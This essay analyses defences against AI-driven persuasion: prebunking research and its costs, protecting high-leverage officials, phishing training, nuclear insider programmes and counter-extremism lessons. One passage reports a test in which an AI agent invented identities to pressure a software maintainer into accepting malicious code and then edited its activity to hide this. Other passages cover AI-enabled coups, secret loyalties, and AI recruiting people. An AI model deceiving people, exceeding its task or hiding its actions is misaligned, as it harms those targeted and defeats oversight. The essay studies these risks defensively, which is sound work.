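Free-speech law makes it hard for American governments to block persuasive messages, but it does not stop them from teaching people to resist those messages. One popular method is *prebunking*, also called inoculation, which warns people about a misleading claim or technique before they meet it. A prebunking video costs a few cents per viewer, so a whole country can afford one. Viewers become slightly better at naming a misleading technique when a researcher asks them to, but it is much less clear that they become harder to mislead. Researchers have only begun to test whether prebunking protects people against chatbots.

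### How inoculation is supposed to work

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. He compared it to vaccination. A weakened germ prepares the body for a real infection, and a weakened argument might likewise prepare the mind for real persuasion. An inoculation first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a harmless example and explains what is wrong with it. For instance, it might present the claim that a country must either improve its schools or fight crime, and point out that the country can do both.

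*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes training people against a particular claim, which requires knowing the claim in advance, from training them against a technique. Training against a technique, such as the false choice between schools and policing, could help with claims that nobody has thought of yet, but only if people recognise the technique in a new setting.

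Training videos take about a minute, and viewers only have to watch. Games take longer and make people practise. In the best known, Bad News, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. In a school media literacy course, students can spend weeks on broader skills, such as finding out who is behind a website.

### The YouTube test

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) is the most influential test of prebunking videos. The researchers worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five videos on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos used humorous examples, including a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*, rather than real politics.

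In six experiments with 6,464 Americans, people who watched a video explaining a manipulation technique were better at recognising that technique in made-up social media posts than people who watched a video about freezer burn. The gain was between 0.28 and 0.68 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores normally vary. The videos had smaller effects on which posts people trusted and which they said they would share. Two of the five videos had no clear effect on sharing, and one of those two, about scapegoating, had no clear effect on trust either.

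The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. YouTube showed one to about 5.4 million Americans, and 967,347 of them watched for at least 30 seconds, at an average cost of 5 cents per view. Within a day, YouTube showed some viewers a headline and asked which technique it contained, if any. They chose the right answer about 5 percentage points more often than similar users who had not seen the video. The standardised effect was 0.09, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. An effect of 0.09 corresponds to a gain of at most about 4.5 points.

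Every headline in the YouTube test contained a manipulation technique, so viewers who had become more suspicious of everything would have scored better too. The researchers also had no data on what viewers watched, believed or shared afterwards.

### Google's national campaigns

In autumn 2022 Google ran a much larger campaign in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, with videos on the techniques used in false claims about Ukrainian refugees. Fortune (2023) reported 38 million views, a number Gizmodo noted was more than half the three countries' combined population. Some people watched more than once, so fewer than half may have seen a video. Google said the campaign reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks in the first two weeks. The company's own researchers concluded that viewers were better at spotting the techniques and less likely to pass on falsehoods.

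Later campaigns had uneven results. Moonshot, a contractor that runs such campaigns with Google, reports in *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* that recognition improved by an average of 8.7% in Ukraine, 5.4% in Germany in 2023 and 1.8% in Indonesia the same year. The average was 1.5% across Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and Poland in 2024.

The best field result comes from Instagram. According to *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), which Google funded, British users shown a 19-second video were 21 percentage points better at identifying manipulation in a headline, and the gain lasted five months. But the result rests on 806 quiz answers, although the campaign reached 375,597 people. People who answer a quiz in their feed may also have paid more attention to the video than other users did.

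### How quickly the training fades

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. A text that prepared readers for a misleading petition about climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The effect of the game Bad News fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant.

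The evidence on how long the effects of videos last is inconsistent. In the largest experiment, a video about emotional language still had 78% of its effect after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues also write that video effects lost significance within two weeks. Other researchers found that the gain from the same video had faded within 48 hours.

How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered. A booster video that reviewed how to spot the technique, shown nine days later, preserved the whole effect at 29 days. Showing the original video again preserved about 86%, little more than the 78% with no booster. Reminding people only of the threat did no better than repeating the original video. A campaign that runs the same advertisement every month may therefore waste much of its money.

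### Better judgement or more distrust

People can catch more false stories by getting better at telling true from false, which psychologists call *discrimination* or discernment, or by calling more stories false, including true ones, which is a change in *response bias*. A test that uses only false stories cannot distinguish between the two.

Suppose a reader rejects 60% of false stories and 20% of true ones. After training, she rejects 75% of false stories and 34% of true ones. Her ability to tell true stories from false ones is unchanged on the standard statistical measure. If nine in ten of the stories she reads are true, training raises the number she misjudges from 22 to about 33 out of every 100.

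*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of two similar games, Go Viral! and Bad News. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players became more likely to rate both kinds as false. The researchers argue that this can do more damage than gullibility, since rejecting good evidence for a vaccine is worse than believing that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

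Supporters of inoculation answered with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more distrustful in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false stories that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it.

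Other evidence is less favourable. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that playing Bad News made them clearly better at telling real news from fake, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, swapped the sets for half of their 150 Indian participants and found no improvement, though their sample was too small to rule out a slight gain.

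*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that both media literacy training and inoculation made people more skeptical overall but no better at telling true information from false. Paying people for correct answers did help them tell the difference, which suggests that some mistakes come from a lack of effort.

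These experiments were too short to show what months of practice in a term-long school course would do. Seabrooke and colleagues' table of earlier trials includes one in which 516 Swedish school students aged 16 to 19 played Bad News. They were more discerning afterward, but by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the trial had no control group.

In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) reviewed 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were already better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. They see more room for improvement in helping people believe what is true. General distrust is therefore a bigger worry than it would be if people were too trusting to begin with.

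### From recognising a trick to resisting it

People in a recognition test know they are looking for a trick. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the emotional-language video on 3,832 people scrolling through a simulated feed who had not been told to look for one. When the feed held real tweets, the video had no meaningful effect on what people liked or shared. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was an invented example related to the technique in the video.

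Emotional tweets aren't always manipulative, so people who kept sharing real ones were not necessarily making a mistake. But the video also failed in a feed of invented posts that mixed several manipulation techniques, where the emotional posts were written to be manipulative.

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment that aimed advertisements at 967,640 X users and found no meaningful change in what they posted. This does not settle whether the inoculation video affects posting, because the way X matched advertisements to accounts meant that only about 7.5% of those users could have seen the video or its control. The campaigns cost $15,563 for 140,892 views, or about 11 cents each, twice the price on YouTube.

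### What a year of protection costs

Showing one round of videos to 250 million people, roughly the adult population of the United States, costs $12.5 million at 5 cents a view. If recognition rises by 5 percentage points, 12.5 million more people recognise the technique, at a cost of $1 each. If only a fraction r of them resist it in practice, the cost per person who resists is $1/r.

Nobody has measured r. In the first five experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the average effect on what people said they would share was about a third of the effect on recognition. If r is one-third, which is an optimistic guess, the cost is $3. The simulated feed suggests that r is close to zero, in which case prebunking would not be worth buying at any price.

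Fading means that the defender has to keep paying. The table assumes that every round brings the gain back to 5 points.

| How long the gain lasts | Rounds a year | Cost per year | Per extra person who recognises the technique | Per person who resists (r = 1/3) | Per person who resists (r = 1/10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long enough for one event, with no repeats | 1 | $12.5 million | $1 | $3 | $10 |
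| A month | 12 | $150 million | $12 | $36 | $120 |
| Two weeks | 26 | $325 million | $26 | $78 | $260 |
| Two days | 183 | $2.3 billion | $183 | $549 | $1,830 |

The size of the gain is just as uncertain. If the 1.5% that Moonshot reported for its 2024 campaign means percentage points, every cost per person in the table more than triples. If the Instagram result held for a whole country at 5 cents a view, three rounds a year would be enough. Each extra person who recognised the technique would then cost about 71 cents, but the campaign would protect them against only that technique.

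Reaching everyone would also be harder than the sum suggests, because only 18% of the YouTube users shown the advertisement watched 30 seconds of it. Showing it once to 250 million people would produce about 45 million views for $2.2 million, and the people who skipped it would probably cost more to reach.

A school course costs far more at the start. Ten hours of teaching at $50 an hour, shared among 25 pupils, comes to $20 each, compared with $6 for ten years of monthly videos. To match the videos on price, the course would have to raise recognition by about 17 points and keep it there for ten years. (The teaching costs are illustrative.)

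The defender also has to train many people whom no attacker would have persuaded. In the cheapest case, the defender spends $3 for each person who resists. If the campaign would otherwise have won over 1% of the population, preventing it from persuading one person costs $300. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, so the defender spends less than the attacker only if the campaign would have won over more than about 4 to 6% of people. Prebunking a whole country therefore makes most sense shortly before a single event, such as an election, against a campaign that is likely to reach almost everyone.

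### A warning before the conversation

Nearly all of this research used fixed posts, headlines or articles. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that a conversation with an AI mixes manipulative messages with helpful ones, and that people have to respond in real time. It is unclear whether prebunking also works in such conversations.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that AI models can be told to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing, and the second used Grok 4.5 to discuss topics drawn at random from a list of 15.

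On average, the warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48% without significantly reducing their trust in AI. Telling participants which way the AI would argue brought no detectable further benefit. This is more encouraging than Gallegos and colleagues' finding that labelling a message as AI-written barely changed its effect. The warning may have worked better because it alerted people to the writer's possible motive as well as who the writer was.

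The 48% reduction is an average of percentages over 32 comparisons, and it looks smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved people who saw no warning by an estimated 8.4 points, and the warning reduced that by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The 8.4 estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 16.3. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

It also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether a warning still works a week later. That matters because the warning might not come from the chatbot itself. A chatbot company could display it before every political conversation, though users might soon ignore it, as they do cookie notices. A company that wanted to influence its users would leave it out, as would anyone running a persuasive open model. A government could advertise the warning instead, but people would then have to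 remember it until they next talked to an AI.

### Training against tricks when the AI uses facts

The techniques covered in the videos differ from those of the most persuasive AI in the British experiments, which relied on making many factual claims quickly. Training people against particular claims works better for a few predictable lies, such as a false voting date, but an AI that can produce dozens of claims in one conversation will make some that defenders didn't prepare for.

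A more suitable lesson would be that an AI may select only the facts that suit its side. Orchinik and Rand included this point in their warning and found that the warning's effect did not vary significantly across comparisons that included both factual and emotional appeals. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience an AI's failures, not just hear about them. The short warning had some effect without such practice, although practice might make the effect last longer.

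Orchinik and Rand's experiments do not show whether the warning made people more discerning. The AI argued against any clear opinion a participant held, so resisting it mostly meant keeping that opinion, whether or not it was well founded. Trust in AI is also too general a measure to settle the question, because a person can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a sound argument. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings also weaken beneficial persuasion.

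If training does produce general distrust, some attackers would benefit from it. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation would only need people to dismiss accurate reports that its model had deceived its operators, without having to convince them of anything false. The same distrust could make people less likely to follow public health advice during a biological attack, when recovery depends on their following it.

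### What a decisive trial would measure

A decisive trial would train people and test them at least a month later, without a reminder. Each participant would talk to an AI about a question with a well-established answer. For half, the AI would argue for the right answer, and for the rest, it would argue for a wrong one using claims that were mostly true but carefully selected. Good training would reduce the misleading AI's effect but not the accurate one's. If both effects fell equally, the training would have produced only distrust.

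The trial should also measure behaviour that requires participants to spend money or effort, since the least certain part of the calculation is how much recognising a trick changes what people do. Some participants should face an AI that knows what the training taught and can avoid those techniques, as a real attacker would. Others should talk to it repeatedly for several weeks. An independent team should run the trial, because Google and the inventors of the main videos and games produced much of the favourable evidence.

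Such a trial would be cheap compared with a national campaign. If changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 12,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting that training reduces misleading persuasion by 2 points more than it reduces accurate persuasion. At $10 each, the participants would cost $125,000, or 1% of the price of one round of videos for 250 million adults. Dropouts, repeated conversations and the adaptive AI would raise the cost, but even a trial ten times as expensive would be worth running before a government committed to monthly rounds at $150 million a year.

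## Protecting people whose decisions carry unusual weight

Monthly prebunking videos for every American adult would cost $150 million a year, or 60 cents per person. A defender could instead spend that money on 100,000 high-leverage individuals. At $1,500 per person a year, it could pay for personal briefings and someone to call about a suspicious message. If an attack has to go through one of a few people, protecting them turns part of the persuasion problem into a chokepoint problem.

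Attackers have long known to focus on people whose decisions carry unusual weight. Vinci contrasts the KGB, which concentrated on recruiting powerful individuals, with today's AI influence campaigns, which try to persuade everybody. AI is cheap enough for attackers to target powerful individuals as well as the general public.

### Who they are

| Group | What one of them could do for an attacker | Suitable protection | Its main weakness |
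|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Copy model weights, or release a model that failed a safety test | Approval by two people | Both may take advice from the same AI |
| Government officials | Cancel a safety check, or cut the budget for one | A second, independent adviser | Busy officials may ignore it |
| Military officers | Act on a forged or unlawful order | Verified channels and regular reliability checks | The checks may miss a sincere change of mind |
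| Infrastructure operators | Shut off power, or give an outsider remote access | Calling back on a known number | People skip the call in an emergency |
| Judges | Block or lift a restriction on an AI company | Published reasons and appeals | An appeal may come too late |
| Maintainers of widely used software | Accept malicious code that thousands of firms then install | A second reviewer | Some projects have only one maintainer |

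A judge generally may not discuss a pending case in private with one side, because the other side could not answer. Other institutions could copy this rule. The same problem arises when a judge consults an AI alone, since neither side knows what arguments it produced.

### Impostors and a software maintainer

In 2025 an impostor used AI to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and Signal (Michigan Public, *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*, 2025). One American official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Earlier that year, someone who had apparently obtained the phone contacts of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, called and texted politicians and business leaders, some of whom heard a voice that sounded like hers.

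The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces this impersonation to 2023 and reports that the targets include officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impostors ask for money, documents, access to a contact list or an introduction to someone the victim knows. An introduction is especially useful to them because the next target hears from a real friend.

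The FBI advises people to find the official's number independently and call back, and to agree on a secret word with their family. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how a Ferrari executive stopped a similar attack by asking a question to verify the caller's identity. These checks take little effort and still work when the voice is perfect. They don't help when the persuader is openly an AI, or is a real colleague whom an AI has persuaded.

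AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which AI agents made 122 attempts to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

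Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it open internet access, switched off the developer's misuse filters, and in some runs led agents to believe, falsely, that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident therefore shows that a model can turn to persuasion when a technical task is hard, but it doesn't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

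AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on "human vigilance". In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), security specialists warn against approvals that depend on one person's judgement.

### What phishing training achieves

The maintainer spotted the trick, and employers spend heavily on teaching their staff to do the same. The best evidence suggests that this training works poorly. It comes from phishing tests, in which an employer sends fake scam emails to its own staff and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

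Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Trained staff failed phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The choice of email mattered far more, with some fooling 1 or 2% of recipients and others about 30%. Having recently taken the annual security course made no detectable difference.

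More than half of the lessons in that trial lasted under ten seconds, so it tested training as it happens at work, where people often pay little attention to it. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later. This may be because they were more careful to begin with, but staff who finished a static lesson showed no such benefit.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant effect from training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. But only 462 employees went without training, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and the study could easily have missed a gain of 1.7 points.

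Training can also do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) warns of negative side effects, and *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that lessons can make staff overconfident. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 fake emails each. People who clicked once were more likely to click next time, mostly because of lasting differences between employees. This tendency was stronger among those who engaged with the lesson than among those who dismissed it, perhaps because they learned that a mistake had no consequences. Lessons that explained the email's emotional pull or urged staff to report it largely removed the tendency.

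Keeping the most click-prone staff away from sensitive approvals would help somewhat, but more than 56% of staff in the trial by Ho and colleagues clicked at least once, so most people are vulnerable to some email.

Small improvements in people's ability to spot deception matter little when an attacker needs to fool only one person. Suppose twelve people can each approve a dangerous request alone, and a message has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of them. The chance that it fools at least one is 72%. Training that cut the individual rate by 1.7 percentage points would lower that chance only to 65%.

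AI will probably make convincing emails more common. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a university in which AI-written emails posing as internal messages worked as well as those written by communications professionals. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers tended to find AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were. Personal details added little to political arguments in the British experiments, so they may matter more for impersonating a colleague than for changing someone's mind.

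Colleagues may protect one another better by reporting suspicious emails than training does. Rozema and Davis found that somebody reported the fake email before anyone clicked on it in 36 to 55% of cases, depending on the training group. *Phishing in Organizations* also found that staff reports were an effective way to detect phishing and took little work to process. A ministry could give officials one number to call about odd messages and warn everyone after the first report. This would not help a minister whose AI adviser talks to nobody else, because no colleague could report it first.

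### Lessons from nuclear sites

Phishing tests measure a decision that takes seconds, while nuclear security programmes also deal with slower changes in loyalty and so are more demanding. *Human Reliability Program Workshop* describes how the US Energy Department continuously reassesses people with access to sensitive materials, using supervisors' reviews, medical and psychological assessments, and security checks. An AI company could do the same for staff who can copy its model weights.

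*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, collects cases in which such safeguards failed. Background checks often miss signs of trouble, and they can't catch someone who changes after being hired. Colleagues may notice the change and keep quiet. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told other workers to "look out" if a holy war came, but apparently none of them reported it. Yemen later arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

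In one study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, 97% had caused a supervisor or colleague concern beforehand. This makes monitoring look more promising than it is, because the study left out employees who caused concern but never sabotaged anything. Bunn and Sagan's own cases have the opposite bias because they chose failures. Their guide therefore can't show how many attacks reliability programmes prevent.

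These programmes look for disgruntlement, drug abuse, personal difficulties and shifting political allegiances. An official who has come to depend on an excellent AI adviser may show none of these signs and get better reviews than before.

The other main safeguard at nuclear sites and banks is approval by two people, which can also fail. Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault, but in 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders working together.

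The rule also protects less if many people can give the second approval. If any two of the twelve people in the example could approve a request together, a message sent to all twelve would still fool at least two 34% of the time. If only three people had access and two had to agree, the figure would fall to about 3%. Cutting the number of people with access can therefore reduce this risk more than training them.

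### Briefings, second advisers and limits on one model

Intelligence services brief officials on how foreign agents approach people, and a similar briefing could cover AI persuasion. In Orchinik and Rand's study, a short warning that an AI may argue only one side reduced the AI's effect on attitudes, at least immediately afterwards. Repeating such a warning to a few thousand officials would cost very little.

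Officials could also check one AI system against another from a different company, though the two may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar material. Vinci suggests testing a model with questions whose answers you already know. This can expose a careless or crudely biased model, but it would miss one that answers honestly until an important decision comes up.

A stricter measure would limit how far officials can rely on one model in private. A ministry could keep a record of what an AI advised on major decisions, let auditors read it, and ask some staff to form a view without using the model. The argument for this is based on reasoning, not trials. The ministry would lose time and some good advice, so the measure makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as handing over control of a power grid.

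### When AI replaces people who could refuse

All these measures protect important people, but one of those people may be the attacker. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. Coup leaders have needed soldiers to carry out the coup and officials to run the country afterwards, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do that work, the leader no longer needs their cooperation.

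They describe three dangers. A leader might make an institution's AI workforce loyal only to the leader. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into AI systems that others then adopt. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves.

Automation would leave defenders with fewer people to protect, but each of them would matter more. A misaligned AI might have to persuade only one leader, and fewer subordinates would be in a position to object. A reliability programme that answers to that leader would offer no protection if the AI succeeded.

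A defender therefore needs to limit how many people can take a dangerous step alone and increase how many must consent to it. Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies that include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

### People who are not on the list

No list of important people will be complete. The agent in AISI's test found a target by looking up who could approve the code, and few governments would have thought to brief that maintainer. The people who matter also change from week to week. A junior budget official, for example, becomes important when drafting the line that funds DNA screening. Defenders can partly avoid this problem by protecting the decision itself, for example by requiring a second review of every change to widely used software, whoever maintains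 it.

Influence also passes through people who make no important decisions themselves, such as a minister's assistant, speechwriter or husband. If a defender also covered ten associates of each of the 100,000 people, the budget per person would fall from $1,500 to about $136.

Close monitoring of so many people would be intrusive, and some could reasonably refuse it. Staff at a nuclear site accept psychological assessments as a condition of the job, but a volunteer who maintains free software has made no such agreement. A government that monitored judges or opposition politicians could use what it learned against them, and a record of their conversations with AI would be valuable to a blackmailer. Monitors would also have to judge people's opinions. An employee who argues for fewer restrictions on AI may have spent months talking to a persuasive model, or may have reached that view by thinking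 about the question.

Voters are the largest group this approach leaves out. They choose many of the officials on the list and sometimes decide policy directly. An attacker who cannot persuade a minister can try to get a different one elected, and briefings for officials do nothing to prevent that.

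## What programmes against violent extremism teach about AI recruitment

An AI that needs someone to rent a laboratory or carry a package can recruit a person who holds no public office and is on no list of people to protect. Governments have worked on a similar problem for two decades, because terrorist groups also recruit a few people from a very large population, often through long conversations and the offer of somewhere to belong. Programmes against violent extremism are therefore the nearest precedent for defending against AI recruitment, although researchers still know little about which of them work.

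### Communities, people at risk and people who want to leave

Primary programmes work with whole communities, for example through sports clubs or public meetings run by police. *Police programmes that seek to increase community connectedness for reducing violent extremism* (Mazerolle, Eggins and colleagues, 2020) explains the assumption behind this work: people who feel they belong and trust those around them are harder to recruit.

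Secondary programmes help particular people who seem at risk. In Britain, a teacher or doctor worried about someone can refer them to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme. A panel of local officials and police may then offer support, such as a mentor, through a scheme called Channel. The vast majority of people in Channel have not committed a relevant offence and are not under investigation for one.

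Tertiary programmes help people who have already joined an extremist movement to leave it. They may aim for *disengagement*, where a person leaves the group and stops taking part in violence, or *deradicalisation*, where the person also gives up its beliefs. The Danish city of Aarhus combined secondary and tertiary work. Its police and council offered mentors and help with housing and education to young people drawn to the war in Syria and to those who came back from it.

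### What the evaluations found

The Campbell Collaboration, an international network that reviews research on social programmes, has found very few studies that compare people in programmes against violent extremism with similar people outside them.

| What the review covered | Studies of effectiveness that qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Police work with communities | 1, from 2,273 search results | Mixed, small to medium effects on what people said about themselves |
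| Messages that challenge extremist stories | 19, of which 12 were randomised | Small effect on risk factors, discouraging evidence on intent to act violently |
| Individual support ("case management") | 0, though 47 studies examined how programmes ran | Unknown |
| Programmes for people up to 19, outside the justice system | 1, though 29 studies examined how programmes ran | Large effect, but a serious risk of bias |

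The only qualifying study of police work with communities evaluated a Muslim-led American programme. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) reports that nobody has checked whether the American programme's effects lasted. The comparison group did better on one question, about making friends with people of other races.

The youth study took place in an East African city and measured whether people joined a violent group, which is far more useful than asking their opinions. All the participants attended group sessions, and some also received individual support at home. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation Amongst Children* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025) reports that the odds of joining were 82% lower for those with home support. But the margin of error on that reduction runs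 from 10% to 96%, and the study's design does not rule out other explanations.

The evidence on messages gives little support for trying to argue recruits out of their views. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) found that some kinds of message reduced hostility towards other groups. Inoculation lowered risk factors overall, but straightforward persuasion had no significant effect. Most participants were school or university students, so the results may not apply to people whom a recruiter has already reached.

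Comparison groups are rare partly because refusing help to someone who may become violent is hard to justify. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, add that nobody knows how many participants would have become violent without help. A low rate of violence would also make a programme's effect hard to detect. If 1% of participants would otherwise turn violent and a programme halved that, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

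The evidence for the best-known programmes is also weak. Lewis and colleagues searched for studies in Danish as well as English, but found no evaluation of individual support that met their standard. About 30 people left Aarhus for Syria in 2013, and only one or two in 2014. The city's programme may have contributed to the drop, but most of those who wanted to go may already have left.

Channel's failures are easier to see than its successes, because nobody hears about the attacks it prevents. Schools referred Axel Rudakubana to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. Officials closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology, and in July 2024 he murdered three girls in Southport. One case cannot show how often Channel works.

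The Redirect Method, which Google's Jigsaw developed with Moonshot, used advertisements to direct people who searched for Islamic State material to videos that undercut the group's propaganda. About 320,000 people watched the videos during an eight-week pilot. The pilot measured clicks and minutes of viewing, which don't show whether anyone decided not to join.

### The end of an American programme office

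The US government nearly closed its main prevention office while the office's value was still uncertain. The Center for Prevention Programs and Partnerships, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had given nearly $90 million to community groups and local police since 2020, according to ProPublica. In March 2025 the department dismissed nearly a fifth of the centre's staff, and its director resigned the same night. Allam (2025) reported in *The Intern in Charge* that his replacement was a 22-year-old with no apparent national security expertise. By July the staff had fallen from 80 to fewer than 20, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

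On 21 July the department cancelled grants already under way. One had helped pay for a team in three Michigan counties that tries to spot and help people who might become violent. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Sues DHS, FEMA to Recover Grants to Combat Terrorism* (2026) credits the team with several successful interventions. Michigan and other states sued in February 2026. In their complaint, published by the Colorado Attorney General (2026), they call the grants the only federal money dedicated to local prevention of this kind.

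By 2026 the centre had five employees, according to *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The department had moved the grants to its emergency management agency, and the president's 2027 budget would end them.

Deccan Herald's *Trump administration gutted program aimed at preventing targeted violence* reports that a department spokeswoman defended the cuts by calling the centre's role "insignificant and ineffective". The evidence is too weak to justify her confidence or that of the centre's defenders. Without good trials, we cannot conclude that the programme failed or that the interventions listed as successes made a difference. But an office that cannot show its results is easy to cut, and a programme against AI recruitment would be equally vulnerable to cuts.

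### Looking for 500 recruits among 50 million users

Unlike a teacher or police officer, an AI company has a record of what the recruiter said, and it might scan conversations to find recruits. Suppose 500 of its chatbot's 50 million users have become recruits, and a test catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The test would flag 475 recruits and about 500,000 other people, so a flagged user would have roughly a 1 in 1,050 chance of being a recruit. Spending half an hour checking each flagged user would keep about 140 staff busy for a year.

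Real tests would probably be worse than this. Neyroud and colleagues describe a review that found some of the factors most central to assessing risk are only weakly linked to radicalisation. The strongest predictors were those already known to predict ordinary crime.

Improving the test enough to solve the problem would be hard. For half the flagged users to be recruits, the test could wrongly flag at most about one in 105,000 innocent users.

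Evidence from another source would help more. A second test with the same error rates, applied to everyone the first one flagged, would leave 451 recruits and about 5,000 others, or about one recruit in every 12 people. This assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently, but two programs reading the same conversation would not. A brother might notice that his sister has left her job and is buying laboratory equipment, which may not come up in the conversation.

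Checking people whom an AI would have a reason to recruit also helps. If 5 of the 5,000 people with access to a dangerous pathogen were recruits, the original test would flag about 5 recruits and 50 others. A laboratory could look into those 55 cases with some care.

The response to a flag matters as much as the number of people flagged. Half a million police visits would be an outrage. If the company only moved a flagged conversation to a different model, or suggested that the user talk to a friend, a false alarm would do most people very little harm.

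### What carries over to AI recruitment

The case for relying on people who know the recruit rests mainly on that arithmetic, since no good trial has compared referrals with other ways of finding people. But friends and relatives will not report someone if they expect it to ruin that person's life. An AI's recruit may already have broken the law by passing on a password or lying to an employer, and the AI could use the fear of prison to keep the recruit loyal. A helpline that offered advice before involving the police would give the recruit and the family a reason to call. Some offences are too serious to delay involving the police, and the helpline's staff would have to be honest with callers about which ones.

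Practitioners in the studies that Lewis and colleagues reviewed similarly stressed the importance of skilled staff who could build trust with extremists. According to some of the studies, counter-terrorism laws could undermine efforts to rehabilitate people. These are judgements about how to run a programme well and do not prove that it prevents violence.

Programmes can also do harm by treating a whole group as suspects. The Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, criticised the official warning signs of violence as so broad or common that they invited bias. Neyroud and colleagues warn that badly chosen risk factors can stigmatise communities and so increase the risk of radicalisation. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to treat everyone who is lonely, or fond of a chatbot, as a possible recruit. Many of them would hide their chatbot use, and they would have a little more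 reason to believe an AI that told them nobody else understood them.

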